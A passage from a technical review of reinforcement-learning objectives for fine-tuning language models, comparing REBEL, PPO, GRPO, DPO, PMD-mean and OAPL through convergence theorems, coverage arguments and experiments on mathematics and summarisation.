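Gao and colleagues prove such a theorem for REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratio to differences in reward and resets its reference every round. One response in each pair comes from the latest policy π_t and the other from a source μ. Suppose that in every round the fit has an expected squared error of at most ε_reg on new pairs from the same sources. Let π′ be any policy to compare with, and let C be the largest ratio π′(y|x)/μ(y|x). After T rounds with a suitable β, at least one of the learned policies has a mean reward that falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

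√(1/T) + √(C · ε_reg).

The bound follows from viewing each imperfect update as an exact update for a slightly wrong reward, f_t(y) = β log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)). Whatever policy the fit produces, π_{t+1} equals π_t · exp(f_t/β), which is the mirror-descent update for f_t. Even when the reward changes from round to round, mirror descent's average shortfall shrinks as 1/√T if the f_t stay bounded and β grows as √T. This is slower than the 1/T rate for exact updates on a fixed reward.

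The other term is the cost of following f_t instead of r. In round t, this cost is the average of

(r(y) − r(y′)) − (f_t(y) − f_t(y′)), with y from π′ and y′ from π_t.

REBEL's loss is the average square of the same expression, except that y comes from μ. Replacing μ by π′ raises the average square by a factor of at most C, and an average is never larger than the root of the average square, which gives the bound √(C · ε_reg). One response in each pair should come from π_t because any other source would add a second coverage ratio to the bound. For uniform sampling, that ratio could be as large as the number of possible responses.

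The theorem thus reduces reinforcement learning to a series of supervised regressions. If the policies and the reward share d fixed features, Gao and colleagues note that ε_reg is typically of order d/n for n pairs. With 1,000 features, a million pairs per round and C = 10, the second term is about 0.1. They argue that neural networks should be flexible enough to fit reward differences well, but the theorem assumes a small error and does not bound the number of gradient steps needed to reach it.

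The bound also assumes coverage, but in the language experiments μ is π_t itself, so C depends on the policies that training produces. If the coverage collapse described in the previous section reduced the best response's probability to 10⁻¹⁰, C would be about 10¹⁰ and the bound would be useless. A complete guarantee has to show that training keeps the coverage it started with.

### How accurate each round must be

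Huang and colleagues prove this for a family of methods that they call approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). In each round, the method resets the reference to π_t and then approximates the exact mirror-descent update by any means, such as policy-gradient steps or a squared loss. Let C₀ be the starting model's response coverage. If every round satisfies

KL(π_{t+1} ‖ exact update) ≤ 1/(64 · C₀ · T² · log(eT)),

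then the last policy's mean reward is within β log(2C₀)/T of the maximum, almost the same bound as for exact updates. On most prompts, the optimal responses also keep at least half of their starting probability throughout training.

A rough calculation explains the form of this tolerance. Suppose the optimal responses have probability 1/C₀, and an inexact round lowers that probability by a small fraction s. This change alone contributes about s²/(2C₀) to the KL divergence, so a tolerance of δ allows s to be as large as about √(2δC₀). Over T rounds, these reductions can add up to T · √(2δC₀). Keeping the total below about a half requires δ of order 1/(C₀T²).

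The tolerance is strict. With C₀ = 6, β = 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the theorem requires 25 rounds, each within a KL divergence of about one millionth, and "most prompts" means at least 76%.

Resetting the reference makes it possible to combine a penalty this strong with high accuracy. If the reference is fixed, high accuracy requires a penalty too weak to prevent coverage collapse. β can stay constant across resets because each round moves the policy only a short way, which keeps the round's problem easy, and the moves add up. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with exact gradients on a variant of their collapse example. A penalised policy gradient that reset its reference every 100 steps improved its coverage steadily and avoided the long plateau of REINFORCE with a fixed reference.

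Squared-loss methods have a tolerance of their own. It applies to the variance of β ℓ(y) − r(y) over responses from π_t, averaged over prompts:

Var[β ℓ − r] ≤ β² / (4T² · (C₀ log(eT) + e^(S/β))).

S is the largest deviation of β ℓ − r from its mean, over all prompts, responses and rounds. If S/β is small, the example above allows a typical error of about 0.004 in units of reward. If S/β were 20, the allowed error would fall below one millionth. The exponential term arises because the loss averages over responses from π_t, while the guarantee concerns π_{t+1}. A response whose log-ratio is too high by 20 appears about 500 million times too often in the next policy. A single response that never occurred in the data could make S/β this large, so the theorem is useful only where something else limits the errors on unseen responses.

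### Steps and samples for four methods

Fixed features provide such a limit, so Huang and colleagues derive complete rates for policies with frozen features and rewards that are weighted sums of those features. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector, so no reward exceeds B in size. The table gives the orders of magnitude for coming within ε of the maximum reward, omitting constants and logarithms.

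| Method | KL weight β | Rounds | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty, without clipping | B | B/ε | C₀B³/ε³ | C₀B³d/ε³ |
| Kimi objective, mean reward as the constant | C₀^0.25 · B^1.5/ε^0.5 | C₀^0.25 · B^1.5/ε^1.5 | C₀^1.25 · B^3.5/ε^3.5 | C₀^1.25 · B^3.5 · d/ε^3.5 |
| Kimi objective, log-mean-exponential as the constant | B | B/ε | C₀B³/ε³ | C₀^1.5 · B⁴d/ε⁴ |
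| REBEL with both responses from the latest policy | B | B/ε | C₀B³/ε³ | C₀B³/ε³ |

All four methods need about C₀B²/ε² gradient steps per round, the inverse of the tolerance. They differ in the number of rounds and in the number of responses per round.

Replacing β log Z with the mean reward increases the number of rounds because the mean reward is biased. The bias adds an error of order B⁶/β⁴ to the variance above. The tolerance is of order ε²/C₀ for any β, because the number of rounds rises in proportion to β and this cancels β's other effect on the tolerance. The added error stays within the tolerance only if β is at least about C₀^0.25 · B^1.5/√ε. Higher accuracy therefore requires a stronger penalty, which shortens each round's move and adds a factor of 1/√ε to the number of rounds.

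The bias of the log-mean-exponential shrinks as it averages over more responses, so β can stay at order B. To meet the tolerance, each prompt needs about √C₀ · B/ε additional responses, which raises the total from ε⁻³ to ε⁻⁴. These responses are used only to set the constant, like those in A*-PO's first stage.

REBEL cancels the constant exactly, so it needs neither a stronger penalty nor additional responses. The number of responses it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features d. In this setting, the exact update fits every sampled pair with zero error, so the regression has no noise to average out, whereas a policy-gradient estimate remains noisy even at the optimum.

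The differences between the bounds grow with the desired accuracy. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound on the number of responses rises by a factor of 1,000 for REBEL, about 3,200 for the mean reward and 10,000 for the log-mean-exponential. However, these are upper bounds, so the methods may rank differently in practice.

The rates show that these methods avoid an exponential delay, but not that the methods are efficient or that the delay matters at ordinary accuracies. Even if every omitted constant were 1, the ε⁻³ rate would give 10¹² steps at ε = 0.0001, more than the minimum of 6 × 10¹⁰ for REINFORCE with a fixed reference. At ε = 0.00001, the rate would give 10¹⁵ steps, while REINFORCE would need more than 10³⁴. The advantage of resets is therefore provable only at accuracies that no developer could measure, although it appears earlier in the simulation.

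The linear setting is also unusually easy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that a learner who observes rewards can recover the reward's weights exactly by ordinary regression, given enough samples. The learner then doesn't need to draw new responses each round.

### What clipping contributes

For unclipped PPO, the linear policy class and the KL penalty together keep the importance weights below e⁸, about 3,000. Other policy classes have no such limit, so a few very large weights can dominate a batch. Huang and colleagues show that clipping solves this statistical problem. If rewards lie between −R and R and the class contains N policies, including each round's exact update, their clipped method needs on the order of C₀R³ log(N/δ)/ε³ responses, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The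 bound does not depend on how the class is parameterised or on how large the weights become during training.

Their clipping range is the narrowest range guaranteed to leave the exact update unclipped. That update changes each probability by at most a factor of e^(2R/β), so at β = R the range runs from 0.14 to 7.4. By the same formula, the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the earlier PPO example would match a β of about 11R. With a weaker penalty, a range this narrow can exclude the policy the round is meant to reach. The theory therefore suggests tuning the clipping range and the KL weight together.

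The clipped method still includes the KL penalty, and whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question. Clipping makes the objective non-smooth, so Huang and colleagues assume that each round finds a near-maximiser and do not count the gradient steps needed to find it. Their objective also contains the exact KL divergence, which an implementation would have to estimate.

### The mean reward when β is small

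The guarantee for the Kimi objective requires a large β, but Xu and colleagues trained with values between 0.005 and 0.1. Their own analysis of PMD-mean (the same objective) covers small β and pass/fail rewards. It concerns a single round that starts with a success rate of p:

new failure rate ≤ (fraction left by an ideal round) × (old failure rate) + (constant/√p) × (error of the fit).

The theorems assume that the policy class is finite and contains the ideal update, that log-ratios are bounded, and that each round nearly minimises its loss. The fitting error comes from limited data, incomplete optimisation and wrong regression targets.

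Suppose p = 0.05 and β = 0.01. An ideal round leaves about 0.7% of the failures with the mean reward and practically none with the exact constant. But with the exact constant, the fit has to reproduce log-ratios of about −97 for wrong answers, compared with −5 for the mean reward. In the first version of the analysis, the error from limited data grows in proportion to the size of these log-ratios, so PMD-mean has a much smaller error, though it makes slightly less progress in an ideal round.

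Xu and colleagues correct a flaw in that version. It compares the raw targets with the regression solution, and the two differ even with unlimited data. The refined bound removes this permanent error, but its term for limited data is then of the same order for both constants. The only remaining advantage is that the mean reward is easier to estimate from a small group.

This advantage is also limited to groups of up to about 1/p responses, here 20. In larger groups, the squared error in the targets is of order 1 for the log-mean-exponential and of order p²/β², here 25, for the mean reward. The analysis therefore favours the mean reward on hard prompts with small groups and the log-mean-exponential on easier ones. Xu and colleagues suggest raising β in proportion to each prompt's success rate, but leave this for future work.

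Pass/fail rewards also make coverage easier to preserve. Every correct answer is optimal, so the mean reward on a prompt equals the probability of an optimal response, and any round that raises the reward also improves coverage on that prompt. Only graded rewards allow coverage of a prompt to collapse while its reward rises, as with the slightly worse second-best response in the lower bound. With several prompts, updates to shared parameters could still improve results on some prompts while worsening them on others.

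### Guarantees with a fixed reference

A*-PO keeps the starting model as its reference and estimates β log Z in advance. Huang and colleagues compare its guarantee to REBEL's. Such guarantees relate the policy's performance to the accuracy of the regression or the performance of an online learner. They assume coverage by the sampling or reference policy and do not bound the number of gradient steps.

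A short calculation shows where the conditions come from. For any policy π,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = E_π[β ℓ(y) − r(y) + β log Z].

The right-hand side is the regression's average residual on the policy's own responses, so its square is at most the expected loss on those responses. If the loss on each new batch is small before the policy trains on that batch, the penalised shortfall is also small, and the bound contains no coverage ratio. An error in the estimated constant adds directly to this bound. Coverage matters for estimating the constant, because the estimate depends on the reference model producing good responses.

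*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies gradient ascent on the penalised objective itself, with true rewards and fixed features. The samples are prompts, and the paper analyses how well the policy does on new ones. After T steps on n prompts, the shortfall in the penalised objective is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) with full gradients and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) with stochastic gradients. Ignoring constants, reducing the optimisation term (the one in T) to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps with full gradients or 100 million with stochastic gradients.

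Li and colleagues also show that all stationary points in a bounded region have the same value on the training prompts, so training cannot settle at a bad one. Long plateaus are still possible, because their bound on the optimisation error divides by the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance under the current policy, which can become tiny as the policy concentrates on a few responses. When the prompts do not cover the whole feature space, they also assume that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. A model with d features could then have at most d possible responses per prompt, which excludes ordinary text.

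For preferences, Kim and colleagues prove that drawing new responses speeds up DPO even without special exploration. In each round, their method samples pairs from the latest policy, obtains labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and fully minimises the DPO loss, keeping the starting model as the reference. The policy has fixed features, and its weights stay within a distance R of the starting point.

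Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how widely the features vary. For a given policy, they take the ratio of the variation under π* to the variation under that policy, in the direction where this ratio is largest. The constant C_φ is the largest such ratio among policies within a distance R of π*. At a distance r, the ratio is at most e^(2r), which is about 22,000 at r = 5 and 7.4 at r = 1. A first batch that brings the policy from a distance of 5 to a distance of 1 therefore makes the next batch far more informative, and the same happens in later rounds. They call this coverage improvement.

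To bring the weights within ε of their optimal values, with β of about 1/R, the number of preference pairs is of the following order:

- for any method that only uses pairs from the starting model, at least C_φ/ε² in the worst case
- for on-policy DPO, the larger of R²/ε² and C_φ · log(R/ε).

With R = 10, C_φ = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these are a million for the offline method and about 46,000 for the on-policy method. Both grow in proportion to C_φ when coverage is the limiting factor, because both methods must draw their first batch from the starting model. Poor coverage increases the number of samples the offline method needs for every gain in accuracy, while it mostly adds to the on-policy method's total only once.

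The numbers show only how the two requirements scale. Even with ten features, the theorem's minimum batch size includes a further factor of at least 280,000. The proof also assumes that each round fully minimizes its loss, which is easy here because the loss is strongly convex. It therefore does not rule out the collapse that can occur when training takes only a few gradient steps per batch.

### Choosing which responses to compare

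When coverage is the bottleneck, a developer can also change how the pairs are chosen. With exact gradients, mixed samplers make online DPO converge quadratically, as the previous section described. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples by drawing half of the data from the current policy and half from a fixed design, a set of prompts and responses whose features give the most information about every direction of the weights. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed is of order dR²/ε², regardless of the starting model's coverage.

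Computing the design requires known features and an optimisation over the possible responses to every prompt. Nobody can do this for free text. The result still shows that, in principle, well-chosen data can replace many rounds of exploration.

Kim and colleagues also suggest how to divide a label budget among rounds of plain on-policy DPO. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance from π*, the first and last batches should be large, the first because its data are poor and the last because the result must be precise. The batches in between can shrink from round to round without affecting the guarantee.

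In one set of REBEL experiments, Gao and colleagues used a simpler sampler, drawing five responses per prompt and training on the best and the worst. The distribution of best responses covers good policies well, and the larger difference in reward helped in practice. They note that their theorem still applies if the distribution of worst responses covers the current policy, but that coverage is poor. A response at the 90th percentile of reward is about 2,000 times less likely to be the worst of five than to be drawn directly from the policy, and the theorem's bound contains the largest such ratio.

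### Neural networks and tokens

The complete rates above all treat the features as fixed. A real network's features change as it learns, so a gradient step on some responses can change the log-ratios of others unpredictably. The tolerances for APMD apply to any policy class, but no theorem shows that training a neural network meets them. In the example with 25 rounds, the analysis of unclipped PPO requires on the order of a million gradient steps per round, while one to four are common in practice.

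The theorems also treat a whole response as a single choice. If the probabilities of 1,000 tokens each rise by 1%, the probability of the response rises by a factor of about 21,000, so a policy can leave the range that the proofs rely on even when each token's probability barely changes. The clipping theorem concerns whole responses, but PPO and GRPO usually clip per token. Huang and colleagues list varying response lengths and tasks with many rounds of interaction as open problems for their theory.

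### Penalised optimum or maximal reward

Faster convergence is only useful if the policy converges to something people want. With a fixed reference, the training target is π*, which keeps some of the starting model's variety. If the reference is reset between rounds and each round is solved exactly, the policy instead concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

Kim and colleagues regard this as a flaw in REBEL. In the running example with β = 1, judges prefer response B to A 73% of the time, and π* implies the same figure. After five resets, the policy implies 99.3%, so it no longer represents how divided the judges are. Huang and colleagues consider the same concentration a success, because they measure performance by mean reward without a penalty. Mean reward is the natural measure for mathematics problems with a reliable checker.

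All of these theorems assume that the reward or the preference labels are correct, but a learned reward may be wrong. In the earlier example, the reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, but the true value of C could be −1.

| Training at β = 1, with exact updates | Mean score from the reward model | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Fixed reference, any number of rounds | 1.35 | −0.24 |
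| Resets, two rounds | 1.76 | −0.64 |
| Resets, five rounds | 1.99 | −0.98 |

A fixed reference limits the damage from the wrong score, while resetting the reference lets the damage grow towards the worst case. T rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/T, so the number of rounds changes the effective KL weight. A developer who resets the reference and trains on a learned reward has to decide when to stop, and cannot use the reward model's score to do so. Approximate training may behave better than this calculation suggests, as resets did in the experiments on gradient regularisation mentioned earlier.

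The two approaches can be combined. Kim and colleagues propose resetting the reference but replacing the reward r in each round by r − β_c · log(π_t/π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model and β_c is a second weight. If each round is exact, the log-ratio to the starting model changes according to

new log-ratio = (1 − β_c/β) × old log-ratio + r/β,

up to a constant for each prompt. For β_c below β, repeated rounds bring it to r/β_c, so the policy converges to the penalised optimum with KL weight β_c, and β only sets the length of each step. In the example with β = 1 and β_c = 0.5, the probability of C rises from 0.53 after one round towards 0.80 and stops there. The regressions stay as easy as with ordinary resets, but a mistaken score can move the policy only a limited distance from the starting model.

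## Experiments that compare the two kinds of objective

A squared loss and a penalised policy gradient take the same step on average when the responses are fresh, so experiments with fresh data should find no difference between them. The squared loss should do better on old data. Few published comparisons test these predictions cleanly, because the methods compared usually differ in more than the loss. The table lists what differed in the main comparisons.

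| Comparison | Loss | Age of the data | Constant or baseline | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGRO and policy gradient | Different | Same | Similar | Same |
| PMD-mean and GRPO | Different | Same | Similar | Penalty in PMD-mean only |
| PMD-mean and log-mean-exponential | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| OAPL and GRPO | Different | Different | Different | Penalty in OAPL only |
| OAPL and shifted mean reward | Same | Same | Different | Same |
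| REBEL and DPO | Different | Different | Neither needs one | Reset in REBEL only |

### Fresh responses

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing the loss alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. All methods used the same learning rate, four responses per problem and β = 0.001. Averaged over two runs, AGRO's squared loss and a penalised policy gradient improved at the same pace, within statistical error, as the on-policy identity predicts. Both ended about 4% above the starting model on test problems.

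A third version, which also differentiates through the sampling of responses, gained 7%. This gain has no clear theoretical explanation. Suppose the model still matches the reference and solves a problem with probability p. A descent step on the full loss then raises p only if p is above ½ − β, because making successes rarer can also reduce the variance of the reward. At p = 0.3, the term that reduces variance makes correct answers less likely and is 200 times larger than the term that favours them. Gains on easier problems may have outweighed this effect, but two runs on one model are too few to tell.

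### Batches that last sixteen updates

Xu and colleagues compared PMD-mean and GRPO on equally old data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each round generated 16 responses to each of 512 problems and split them across 16 gradient steps, so the last step used responses generated 15 updates earlier. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems each year. The scores below are percentages of correct answers over 32 attempts per problem, averaged over the two years.

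| Method | Updates per batch | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | 16 | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| PMD-mean, range over β | 16 | 17.55–19.58 | 42.55–44.01 |
| Policy gradient | 1 | 18.49 | |

The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, but the smaller model's results at three values of β give a rough idea of the noise. It scored 19.58 at both β = 0.005 and β = 0.02, but 17.55 at β = 0.01, which lies between them. Differences of about two points may therefore be noise. PMD-mean's lead over the policy gradient with fresh data is at most one point, which is within that range, while its lead over GRPO is larger, at 3.8 to 5.8 points.

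With one update per batch, GRPO becomes a policy gradient with standardised rewards, which Xu and colleagues found to perform about as well as the version in the table. Reusing each batch for 16 updates therefore lowered the policy gradient's score by almost five points, but had no measurable effect on PMD-mean. This agrees with the prediction that regression tolerates old data better. Large batches also save time. PMD-mean took 0.0126 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.0569 for the policy gradient with fresh data, which spent 90% of its time generating responses. GRPO can use the same large batches, so PMD-mean's advantage is that it stays accurate at that speed.

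GRPO's 12-point deficit on the larger model has a different cause, which is how GRPO weights tokens. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and GRPO is often unstable on such models. GSPO, another policy-gradient method, replaces GRPO's separate token weights with one weight per response, the geometric mean of the token weights. It scored within 0.05 points of PMD-mean's best result, so the deficit does not come from a weakness that all policy gradients share.

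It is also unclear which part of PMD-mean helps on the smaller model. Apart from a constant factor and division by the response's length, a gradient step multiplies ∇log π(y) by

r(y) − r̄ − β ℓ(y).

The rewards in these runs were 1 and −1, so the advantage r(y) − r̄ could be almost as large as 2. At β = 0.005, a log-ratio of 20 changes the multiplier by only 0.1. Unless log-ratios reach the hundreds, the update is almost an ordinary policy gradient without importance weights or clipping. Xu and colleagues did not test such a policy gradient on old batches, and they ran GRPO and GSPO without a KL penalty. The improvement could therefore come from removing the weights and clipping, from the small penalty, or from both.

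### A dataset that never changes

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained AGRO and a policy gradient only on responses sampled from the starting model. Both methods had the same reward term and β = 0.01. AGRO penalised the squared log-ratio of the whole response, while the policy gradient penalised the KL divergence token by token. AGRO reached higher accuracy on the test problems, both at its peak and after equal numbers of passes through the data. A policy gradient without a penalty collapsed after repeated passes.

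The ranking matches their small tabular experiment, in which only AGRO converged to π* on old data. It is the most direct evidence that the form of the loss matters. However, equal values of β may not produce equally strong penalties. Tang and colleagues note that the gradient of the squared penalty grows with response length, and suggest making β inversely proportional to it. Part of AGRO's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty.

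They also tried a milder mismatch, in which earlier responses replaced fresh ones half the time. AGRO and the policy gradient then did not differ significantly. Both learned more slowly than with fresh data alone, but earned the same reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model. In these experiments, the choice of loss made a visible difference only when the data were very old.

### Lags of fifty steps and more

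Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, tested OAPL at much longer lags. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics problems, using either OAPL or GRPO with additional importance weights. OAPL updated the policy that generated its responses every 50 steps, whereas GRPO's responses were at most one step old. Over three runs per method, OAPL was more accurate on three sets of 2025 competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. The reported figures average each run's best accuracy, which tends to favour unstable methods, but OAPL scored higher despite being the more stable method. It also trained stably when the interval was 100 steps.

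OAPL outperformed GRPO with older data, so fresher data cannot explain its advantage. But its infrequent updates may help, because they tie the policy to one reference for 50 steps at a time. GRPO's responses became much less varied during training, while OAPL's did not. Ritter and colleagues attribute this to OAPL's infrequent updates and KL penalty, neither of which the GRPO runs had. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy gradient with a KL penalty and reference resets has nearly the same convergence guarantee as a squared loss with resets. The obvious control is therefore a policy gradient with OAPL's penalty and update schedule, which Ritter and colleagues did not run.

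The experiments measured pass@k, which is close to a measure of coverage. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so at large k it falls if correct answers disappear from the policy. Both methods improved on the starting model at every k up to 256, with OAPL improving more on average, so neither showed signs of coverage collapse. However, this is a weak test of the theory because pass/fail rewards make coverage easier to preserve.

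For programming, Ritter and colleagues compared OAPL with DeepCoder, a public model that its developers trained with a modified GRPO. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. OAPL used two fixed batches of responses, with about 400 gradient updates on the first. It matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems after training on about 200,000 responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Many of DeepCoder's responses had a lower length limit, but counting those as half still gives a total of about 580,000, almost three times OAPL's.

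This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the loss, because the training recipes differed in several other ways. Ritter and colleagues removed problems that the starting model never solved in eight attempts, which reduces the number of responses needed for training with any loss. They also chose the OAPL checkpoint that scored best of four on the test problems. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, and compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured.

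Fawkes and Hartford tested both kinds of objective on data delayed by 50 steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with three seeds per configuration. They found standard GRPO unusable at this delay, so they compared their own losses, which used no clipping, importance weights or masking, with a tuned version of PPO. PPO's results varied between model families, which they attribute to instability on old data.

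In the same experiment, regression losses that correspond to different divergences gave different trade-offs between reward and the variety of responses, as the researchers' theory predicts. A comparison between regression and policy gradients therefore depends partly on which regression loss the researchers choose.

### Policy gradients built for old data

Policy gradients can also tolerate long lags if the method controls the variance of its importance weights. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the usual training collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with responses up to ten steps old and capped each response's importance weight at 8, which delayed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried. A few responses still came to dominate the updates, and then the policy moved abruptly away from the one that generated the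 data and accuracy fell.

They measured this dominance by the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the importance weight of response i. It equals the batch size when all weights are equal. If one of 16 responses has weight 8 and the others have weight 0.5, it is only about 3.5, so the gradient is about as noisy as one from three or four equally weighted responses.

VCPO lowers the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and replaces the usual baseline with one that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. In the reported experiments, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters trained stably at lags of up to 128 steps. On a multi-turn tool-use task, VCPO with a lag of two steps matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. The collapse at ten steps is therefore a failure of the particular corrections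 used, and a squared loss is only one way to prevent it.

The learning rate also affects how old the data can be before training becomes unstable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, a 2026 study of GRPO without additional corrections for old data, found that training Llama models stayed stable until the product of lag and learning rate reached a roughly constant limit. By that rule, halving the learning rate would roughly double the maximum stable lag. A test of GRPO at one learning rate, such as the 10⁻⁶ that Xu and colleagues used, therefore cannot establish a general limit on lag. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each loss at each lag.

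*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead weights the responses to keep the second moment of the gradient estimate bounded. On Qwen3 models, the resulting GRPO variant outperformed standard GRPO-style methods and other methods designed for asynchronous training, both at fixed delays and when longer responses arrived later.

Old data can slow learning even when training is stable. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing a larger policy lag slowed early training. The study divides a response's age into the time spent generating it and the time it then waits for the trainer, and changing the loss cannot shorten either. The study's method, which controls both delays, gave better results on six mathematics benchmarks than asynchronous training without such control, while keeping the speed advantage over synchronous training.

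### The constant matters more than the theory's ideal suggests

Two research groups kept the squared loss and changed only the constant they subtract from the reward. Both found that the theoretically preferred log-mean-exponential was less stable than a constant close to the mean reward.

Xu and colleagues tested both constants on Qwen2.5-7B. PMD-mean trained stably, while the version with the log-mean-exponential could collapse even at a much larger β. The largest drops in response probability within a round were smaller with the mean reward and grew as accuracy improved, as their formulas predict.

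Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with four responses per problem. Besides varying β, as described earlier, they compared OAPL's constant with their shifted mean reward at lags of 32, 128 and 256 steps. At the longer lags, the shifted mean gave higher accuracy and kept the variety of responses steadier. With OAPL's constant, responses either lost most of their variety or became erratically more varied, depending on the lag. These runs again used a single β for OAPL, whereas Ritter and colleagues set β separately, considering only 1 and 5 for the constant and 0.01 and 0.001 for the regression. The experiments therefore do not show that OAPL is unstable as its developers run it.

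A small calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose two of four responses are correct, correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, and the policy still matches the reference. Each response's gradient is then weighted by its reward minus the constant.

| Constant | Weight on each correct answer | Weight on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| Shifted mean, β = 0.001 | 0.501 | −0.499 |
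| Log-mean-exponential, β = 1 | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| Log-mean-exponential, β = 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.999 |

At β = 0.001, the log-mean-exponential is almost equal to the best reward in the group. Training then lowers the probability of wrong answers but hardly raises that of correct ones, so the probability taken from wrong answers can go to responses outside the batch. With β = 1 in the constant, as in OAPL's implementation, the weights are much closer to those given by the mean reward. The successful OAPL experiments are therefore further evidence for a constant near the mean.

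The calculation also shows that the shift changes the weights very little at small β. Sakhi and colleagues did not test the unshifted mean reward, so although their results support using a constant near the mean, they do not show that the shift itself is useful.

These experiments also help to choose between two explanations of the instability. Sakhi and colleagues attribute it to each response helping to set its own constant. But Xu and colleagues excluded each response from its own constant and training still became unstable, so this cannot be the only cause. In the example above, excluding each response leaves the weights in the last row almost unchanged. Under the limit in Xu and colleagues' analysis, groups of 16 are too small for the log-mean-exponential only on problems that the model solves less than about 6% of the time. The calculation suggests that a very small β can also cause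 trouble on easier problems.

The mean reward's advantage also agrees with the sample rates of Huang and colleagues, although the experiments used a much smaller β than their theorem requires.

### Earlier results on summarisation

The first large comparisons, in 2024, used learned rewards instead of checkable answers. Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarisation, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. The win rates for models with 6.9 billion parameters were as follows.

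| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 68.4 |
| PPO | 77.6 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 78.1 ± 1.7 |

The figures for PPO and REINFORCE come from other papers, so details of training and evaluation may differ. REBEL leads them by at most half a point, well within REBEL's margin of error. These results give no reason to prefer regression to policy gradients for this task.

At 1.4 billion parameters, REBEL had a win rate of 55.1%, against 51.7% for PPO, but REBEL also moved further from the reference policy. In the AGRO experiments, the methods that moved further also earned more reward, but their reward was no higher at a given KL divergence. REBEL's advantage may therefore reflect how far its policy moved from the reference, and comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would be more informative.

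DPO trailed the other three methods by more than nine points at 6.9 billion parameters. REBEL also fits log-ratios by regression, so regression itself cannot explain the gap. DPO learned from a fixed set of preferences, while the other three generated new responses during training and scored them with a reward model. HyPO improved on DPO by sampling new responses during training, which suggests that the lack of such sampling contributed to DPO's lower score.

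The 2024 study of online and offline training by Tang, Guo and colleagues supports this interpretation. They found that online training did better than offline training when both used the same loss. This advantage persisted with losses that do not contrast pairs of responses and with larger policies. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at generating good ones. DPO's weaker performance on summarisation is therefore probably due more to its fixed data than to its logistic loss.

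## What developers report about the objectives they train with

Few developers have compared objectives under controlled conditions at full scale, but several have published the loss they used to train their released models. Such a report is good evidence that an objective can produce a competitive model, given the data, filters and infrastructure around it. It is weak evidence about whether another objective would have done better, because developers don't train a trillion-parameter model twice to compare objectives. Huang and colleagues observe that even the leading open recipes show little consensus on which objective to optimise.

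The table covers models from Moonshot (Kimi), Databricks (KARL, a search agent), DeepSeek, and the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2 (Tülu and Olmo).

| Model | Objective | Reference policy | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Squared loss, mean reward as the constant | Latest policy, reset every round | Implicit in the loss |
| Kimi K2.5 | Clipped policy gradient | Latest policy, reset every round | Squared log-ratio of each token |
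| KARL | Squared loss, log-mean-exponential as the constant | Policy that generated the batch, for at most three rounds | Implicit in the loss |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Reset every 400 steps | k3, with weight 0.001 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO, then PPO | Model at the start of each stage | Kept in both stages |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, then a variant of GRPO | Fine-tuned model for DPO, none afterwards | Dropped after DPO |

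### Moonshot's move away from the squared loss

Moonshot introduced its squared loss with K1.5 in January 2025. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same loss for a model with about a trillion parameters. Xu and colleagues analyse this loss as PMD-mean.

For K1.5, Moonshot compared this squared loss with ReST, a method that fine-tunes on good responses and never lowers the probability of bad ones. The squared loss needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. This result supports learning from failures, but policy gradients also do that, so the comparison is not evidence for regression over policy gradients.

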